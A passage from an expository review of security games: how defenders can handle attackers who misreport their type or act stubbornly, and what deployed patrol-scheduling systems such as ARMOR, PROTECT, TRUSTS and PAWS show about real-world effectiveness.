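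The algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time for security games with a finite list of types, though the problem is NP-hard for Stackelberg games in general. It tests whether a given share is possible, starting with the types against which the defender does best. For each further type, it chooses enough coverage to preserve that share and to stop earlier types from gaining by imitating it. Every type then has a reason to be honest under the resulting policy.

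A simpler policy has been proposed for an unlimited or unknown list of attacker types. The defender uses the equilibrium coverage for the type she sees, but changes it slightly at random to steer the attacker to one of the tied targets, with higher odds for those where she loses less. An honest attacker doesn't mind which tied target he gets, but an impostor can no longer count on attacking the one he really wants.

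The measured gain from countering manipulation depends on whether the attacker can plausibly claim that the game is zero-sum. In simulations with 100 randomly generated types, Gan and colleagues found that the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation, and that their policies brought only a "marginal" improvement. When they added a zero-sum type to the list, the best policy did much better than playing the equilibrium for the apparent type, and often preserved nearly all of the payoff she would get if the attacker were honest. They plot these gains but give no exact figures. A real attacker can often make the zero-sum claim convincingly, since wanting to do as much harm as possible is a believable motive.

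A defender who relies on a range of payoffs doesn't face this problem, because she doesn't learn from the attacker's behaviour, but she usually has to be more cautious.

### Attackers who don't respond

Learning helps only if the attacker reacts to what the defender does. In *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game*, Cheng, Chen and Hong (2023) study a repeated game with two targets in which the attacker plays a best response with some probability and otherwise follows a fixed, stubborn strategy regardless of what the defender does. Under the stubborn strategy, once he has attacked target 1, he attacks it again.

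Cheng and colleagues propose a zero-determinant strategy for the defender. The same kind of strategy later served as a substitute for computing the equilibrium, since it takes less computation. It keeps the two players' average payoffs on the line between the payoffs from two outcomes, in which the defender guards target 1 and the attacker attacks either target 1 or target 2. Whatever the attacker does, the defender therefore receives on average at least the lower of her payoffs from these two outcomes.

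Their formula makes her guard target 1 after every round in which she guarded it, so unless the payoffs are exceptional, she ends up guarding it permanently. In the earlier game with one guard and two targets, this compares with the single-round equilibrium as follows:

| Defender's strategy | Against an attacker who always hits target 1 | Against one who best responds |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 permanently | 1 | −1 |
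| Guard it two thirds of the time | −1 | −0.67 |

In this example, if the attacker stubbornly attacks target 1 in more than one round in seven and best responds in the others, the defender does better by always guarding that target than by playing the equilibrium. Below that share, no other fixed probabilities of guarding each target do better than the equilibrium.

Against an attacker who always best responds, she loses 1/3 in this game by guarding permanently, which agrees with the bound in the paper. Cheng and colleagues also describe cases where the zero-determinant strategy loses nothing compared with the equilibrium. In these cases, the attacker must do at least as well at target 1 when it is guarded as when it is not, which ordinary security games rule out.

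In a simulation of a computer network, the zero-determinant strategy always did better than the equilibrium when the attacker best responded less than 21 percent of the time, and always did worse when he best responded more than 78 percent of the time. A second simulation, in which the attacker had to learn from past rounds how to respond, showed the same pattern at 10 to 20 percent and at 80 to 90 percent.

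The defender has to know which target the attacker is stubborn about, because permanently guarding the wrong one would leave the attacker's favourite unguarded. The results also cover only two targets, or two groups of targets with the same payoffs within each group. Cheng and colleagues leave the general case open.

### False models that fit the evidence

Watching more attacks doesn't always correct a false model. Suppose the defender of the two targets believes that an unguarded target 1 is worth 3 to the attacker, when it is really worth 2. She covers it two thirds of the time, and he attacks target 2, as she expects. Reducing the coverage to 0.60 would raise her payoff from −0.67 to −0.60, but she has no reason to try it because the attacks match her predictions. The defender who has learned false payoffs from a deceptive attacker likewise sees nothing that would lead her to change her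 coverage.

Game theorists call a stable situation of this kind a Berk-Nash equilibrium. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) defines it as a situation in which each player acts optimally according to a model that may be false, but that best fits what happens among the models the player considers. In the paper's network games, a player's best action depends on a weighted sum of other players' actions. The player approximates this sum with another formula and chooses the parameters that minimise the squared error. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) applies the same concept to attackers and defenders who revise their conjectures as they play.

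*Learning in Conjectural Stackelberg Games* (2025) extends the idea to leaders who act on conjectures about how others will behave. It assumes no particular form for these conjectures and proves that its learning algorithm converges. But a defender whose beliefs have settled may still be wrong about how the attacker would respond to coverage she hasn't tried.

The defender can also choose a strategy that depends less on having the right model. Rahman and colleagues repeated their test of a fixed quantal strategy against different kinds of attackers in eight versions of the game, which varied the reward for catching the attacker, the penalty for letting him escape, and the costs. The kinds of attackers it won against, and the kinds it narrowly lost against, were the same in every version. Its largest advantage was against an attacker who chose whichever nearly tied option was worst for the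 defender, and doubling the reward for a capture raised that advantage from about 1.1 points to 2.9.

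## What deployed systems show

Police, air marshals, coast guards and park rangers have planned patrols with software built on security games. Their records could show how the equilibrium strategy performs against real attackers, who are not given a table of payoffs, but only two of the four best-known systems, ARMOR and IRIS, compute a plain strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

| System | What it schedules | How it models the attacker |
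|---|---|---|
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport | Checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and dog patrols in the terminals | Several types, each choosing a best response |
| IRIS, Federal Air Marshal Service | Marshals on international flights | Chooses a best response |
| PROTECT, US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in a port, and what the crew does in each area | Noisy, following quantal response |
| PAWS, wildlife parks | Ranger patrols | Poachers whose habits it learns from patrol records |

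The Coast Guard began using PROTECT in the Port of Boston in April 2011. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, assume a quantal attacker with $\lambda=1.5$, which gave the defender the best average payoff against attackers with a $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 4. But Pita (2012), in *The Human Element*, says the Coast Guard's system uses MATCH, the method that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes. On either account, PROTECT does not use the plain equilibrium, so its record is not evidence for it. Pita, who helped to build ARMOR, warns that the strict assumptions behind the earlier systems may seriously degrade their performance in practice.

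### Why efficacy is hard to measure

An airport may go without attacks because its patrols work or because nobody planned an attack. ARMOR's developers discuss this problem in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Attacks are too rare to count, and measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks the patrols had deterred. The police could switch the software on and off and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues call this impractical at best and unethical at worst.

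Even a long trial of that kind might mislead. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning*, point out that attackers respond to the security they have watched over time. If the police alternated between two methods, attackers would see a mixture and might behave differently than they would under either method alone.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of evidence. Mathematical comparisons are cheap and precise but depend on the model's assumptions. Tests with real staff and equipment rely on fewer assumptions but cost more and are hard to repeat.

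### Comparisons inside the model

Jain and colleagues calculated the most striking figures for ARMOR using four sets of payoffs from the airport's dog patrols. They compared the equilibrium schedule with one that sends the dogs to terminals at random with equal odds. With six dogs, the random schedule gave the defender an average payoff of −1.47. The equilibrium schedule gave her 1.11 with only three dogs and 4.41 with six.

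The equilibrium schedule could not have done worse in this comparison, because it is by definition the best schedule against the attacker in the model. Only the size of the gap is informative, and that depends on the payoffs and on the assumption that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. This assumption helps the equilibrium schedule more than the equal-odds schedule, because the equilibrium schedule usually makes more targets equally attractive to the attacker.

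Taylor and colleagues tested how much the tie-breaking rule matters for the dog patrols. Averaging 161 trials for each number of dogs, they found that the defender's payoff was similar whether the attacker broke ties in her favour, at random or against her. This is evidence against the criticism that predicted values are too high, although an average can hide large losses in a few games, like those in the pirates and treasure game.

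Taylor and colleagues also multiplied the defender's losses from successful attacks by four. The checkpoint strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But this test varied only the defender's payoffs, which don't affect the coverage in simple games with one type of attacker. They acknowledge that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

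Comparing ARMOR with the airport's old routine is closer to the choice the police faced. Before ARMOR, officers rotated checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes, and they never used the same checkpoint two days running. Jain and colleagues simulated attackers who watched for up to 100 days and looked for such patterns. ARMOR's strategy gave the defender a higher average payoff than either a fixed cycle or a random schedule that avoided repeats. Some of this gain comes from removing the pattern, which choosing checkpoints with equal odds would also do. The simulation doesn't separate that part from the gain due to the equilibrium's choice of odds.

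For the air marshals, the same researchers combined a week of real flight data with invented payoffs. In the largest region, with 2,571 flights, assigning marshals to flights with equal probability achieved 81 percent of the equilibrium's predicted value. That percentage would change if every payoff were a few points higher or lower.

PROTECT's developers ran similar simulations, in which the quantal strategy earned a higher payoff than the plain equilibrium strategy across the range of attackers they considered realistic. When boats covered targets up to 10 or 20 percentage points more or less often than planned, the quantal strategy did better at every $\lambda$ tested. The equilibrium strategy leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst payoff, so an error is likely to leave one of them with less coverage than planned. These results also depend on a model, since the simulated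 attackers followed the quantal response formula that the quantal strategy assumes.

### Expert judgement and continued use

James Butts, who directed the airport police, said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer". Erroll Southers, the assistant chief, told a congressional hearing that the airport was safer than it had been eighteen months earlier, partly because of ARMOR. According to Taylor and colleagues, Israeli transport security experts also judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The police could override the software's schedules but chose not to.

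Such experts would probably notice an obvious flaw, and they may have seen confidential information that researchers haven't. But they can't observe deterred attacks either, and the police were judging a system they had chosen themselves. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and began a pilot programme as a result, but disclosed no details.

Jain and colleagues consider the fact that agencies adopted the software and kept using it perhaps the most conclusive evidence that it works well. An agency with officers' time and its own reputation at stake has good reason to drop a tool that produces bad schedules. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020) report in *AI for Social Impact* that internal evaluations led the airport police to keep ARMOR for ten years.

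An agency may also keep scheduling software because it saves work. If two dogs each spend two hours at the airport and can visit any of seven terminals each hour, there are 2,401 possible schedules, and people are bad at choosing among them at random. Any program that drew schedules at random would solve this problem, whether or not it computed an equilibrium. Not every agency started from a predictable rota, either. Before IRIS was in use, Teamcore (2008), the research group behind ARMOR and IRIS, published a statement in which the air marshals said that unpredictability was already a key feature of their strategy.

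It is unclear which of the four systems are in use in 2026. Perrault and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the air marshals were still using IRIS. In 2018, Sinha and colleagues listed Boston, New York and Los Angeles among the ports with PROTECT. PAWS was then due to become part of SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use to record patrols. SMART describes a field test of PAWS at a reserve in Belize. According to Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025), Kafue National Park in Zambia uses SMART to collect data from 49 patrol teams. This doesn't show that rangers there use PAWS, since hundreds of parks adopted SMART before PAWS was connected to it.

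### Before-and-after counts

Officers at Los Angeles airport checkpoints found 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full calendar year. In January 2009, they found guns in seven stops, including 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle in a single stop.

These increases are large, but much else changed at the same time. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and kept it in one place. Afterwards, a bigger security budget paid for several, which the police moved during the day. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that the program also took away much of the officers' discretion over which cars to search, so they searched airport employees more often. By January 2009, ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Without a matching figure for the earlier period, nobody can tell whether officers found more per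 car or searched more cars. Jain and colleagues themselves warn against reading too much into the counts.

It is also unclear how the counts relate to terrorism. Someone with drugs or a gun in the car may have no plan to attack the airport. If the patrols deterred people from bringing weapons, finds should eventually fall, so either a rise or a fall could be a sign of success.

Taylor and colleagues suggest comparing arrests at checkpoints with arrests by other means over the same period. If only checkpoint arrests rose, a general increase in crime would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would still not separate the effect of ARMOR's odds from the effect of the extra checkpoints. The airport also considered the necessary figures too sensitive to release.

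In Boston, the Coast Guard recorded how often its boats visited each part of the port. Before PROTECT, patrols peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another, and crews sometimes visited less valuable areas more often than more valuable ones. With PROTECT, the weekly dip disappeared and the more valuable areas consistently received more visits. These records are good evidence that the software changed the patrols as intended, but they don't show how attackers responded.

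Crews also reported more illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff. An and colleagues credit the combination of PROTECT and better guidance to crews on how to patrol. The Coast Guard had also redrawn its patrol areas and revised the activities crews carried out in them.

### Mock attackers

The Coast Guard had a team examine the port as someone with ties to al-Qaeda might. The team assessed the patrols before and after PROTECT and reported that deterrence had improved. An and colleagues call this a "positive trend" but give no figures. The team also supplied the improved guidance for boat crews, so it was partly assessing its own contribution.

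A live test, in which security staff try to get past the real defences, would be more realistic. Taylor and colleagues had no such test of ARMOR. They explain that these tests are rare because some guards have to know about them in advance so that nobody gets hurt, and because a single attempt may not be representative.

### Trials on the Los Angeles Metro

Fare evasion happens often enough that it can be counted. Passengers on the Los Angeles Metro could board without passing a ticket gate, and the sheriff's department sent officers to check tickets on trains and in stations. Researchers first gave the officers fixed equilibrium schedules from the TRUSTS system, but interruptions disrupted four of the first five trial patrols. An officer who stopped to write a citation could miss the next train, which would make the rest of the schedule useless.

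Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, replaced the fixed schedule with a plan, shown on a smartphone app, that gives officers a next step from whatever station and time they have reached. In simulations where officers abandoned a fixed schedule after an interruption, a 5 percent chance of delay raised fare evasion from 11 to 74 percent, but evasion barely rose under the new plan.

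They then compared this plan with a random one, which chose each step with equal odds, on the Blue Line over 21 weekdays in July and August 2013. Two officers patrolled for up to two hours a day, following the game-theoretic plan on 11 days and the random plan on 10, without knowing which they had. If a schedule seemed unproductive, the officers could ask for a new one from a better location. They did so on eight of the ten days with the random plan but never with the game-theoretic one, so the random plan's results partly reflect the officers' experience.

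| Average per 30 minutes | Game-theoretic plan | Random plan |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.77 | 60.85 |
| Warnings | 10.42 | 6.48 |
| Citations | 5.03 | 3.07 |
| All captures, including arrests | 15.52 | 9.55 |
| Captures per 100 passengers checked | 16.0 | 15.7 |

The increase in captures was statistically significant, although the test treated each half-hour as independent even when several came from the same patrol. This comparison is the strongest field evidence for a schedule computed from a security game, because both plans ran on the same line, in the same weeks, with the same number of officers.

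The last row of the table, calculated from the published averages, shows that the gain came from checking more passengers. Officers with the game-theoretic plan checked 59 percent more passengers and caught almost the same share of those they checked. The plan used ridership figures to send officers where there were more people. Delle Fave and colleagues accept that posting officers at the busiest places might have done as well or better over the 21 days. They had no time to test this, and they expect that passengers would eventually learn to avoid fixed posts.

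The trial also did not test the advantage of commitment, because, as Delle Fave and colleagues point out, passengers had too little time to learn the odds. The model was zero-sum, so the Stackelberg strategy was also a maximin strategy, and the usual worry about ties being broken in the defender's favour did not arise. The trial counted captures, so it can't show whether fewer people travelled without a ticket. Delle Fave and colleagues propose an experiment lasting perhaps a year to see how passengers adapt.

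Another test on the Metro dealt with terrorism. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes an eight-hour exercise in which 80 officers protected ten stations. They followed schedules made by people for the first three-hour patrol and game-theoretic schedules for the second. Observers rated security at each station every half-hour, and the game-theoretic schedules scored higher on 11 of 12 questions. However, the officers had three hours of practice before they used the game-theoretic schedules, and it was later in the day. Nobody staged an attack, so the ratings measured only how secure the stations seemed.

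### Field tests in wildlife parks

Poaching leaves more evidence than terrorism. Rangers at Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand snares a year, which provides data for training PAWS. The data still have gaps because rangers can miss well-hidden snares and rarely visit some areas.

In the first field test, rangers went to two rarely patrolled areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda, where the model predicted poaching. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91 percent of earlier months. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls the result inconclusive because the test had no control group.

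In an eight-month test, rangers then went to 27 areas that the model had rated as either high or low risk. Perrault and colleagues report that the rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. Xu and colleagues consider this more convincing, but note that only 9 percent of the areas were high-risk. They ran larger tests with three levels of risk at Murchison Falls and at Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, where rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in one month.

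Comparing areas with different predicted risk is a test of how accurately PAWS predicts where snares are. A test of the patrol strategy would have to use the same predictions and the same number of rangers in two similar sets of areas, plan the patrols differently in each, and compare how much poaching followed.
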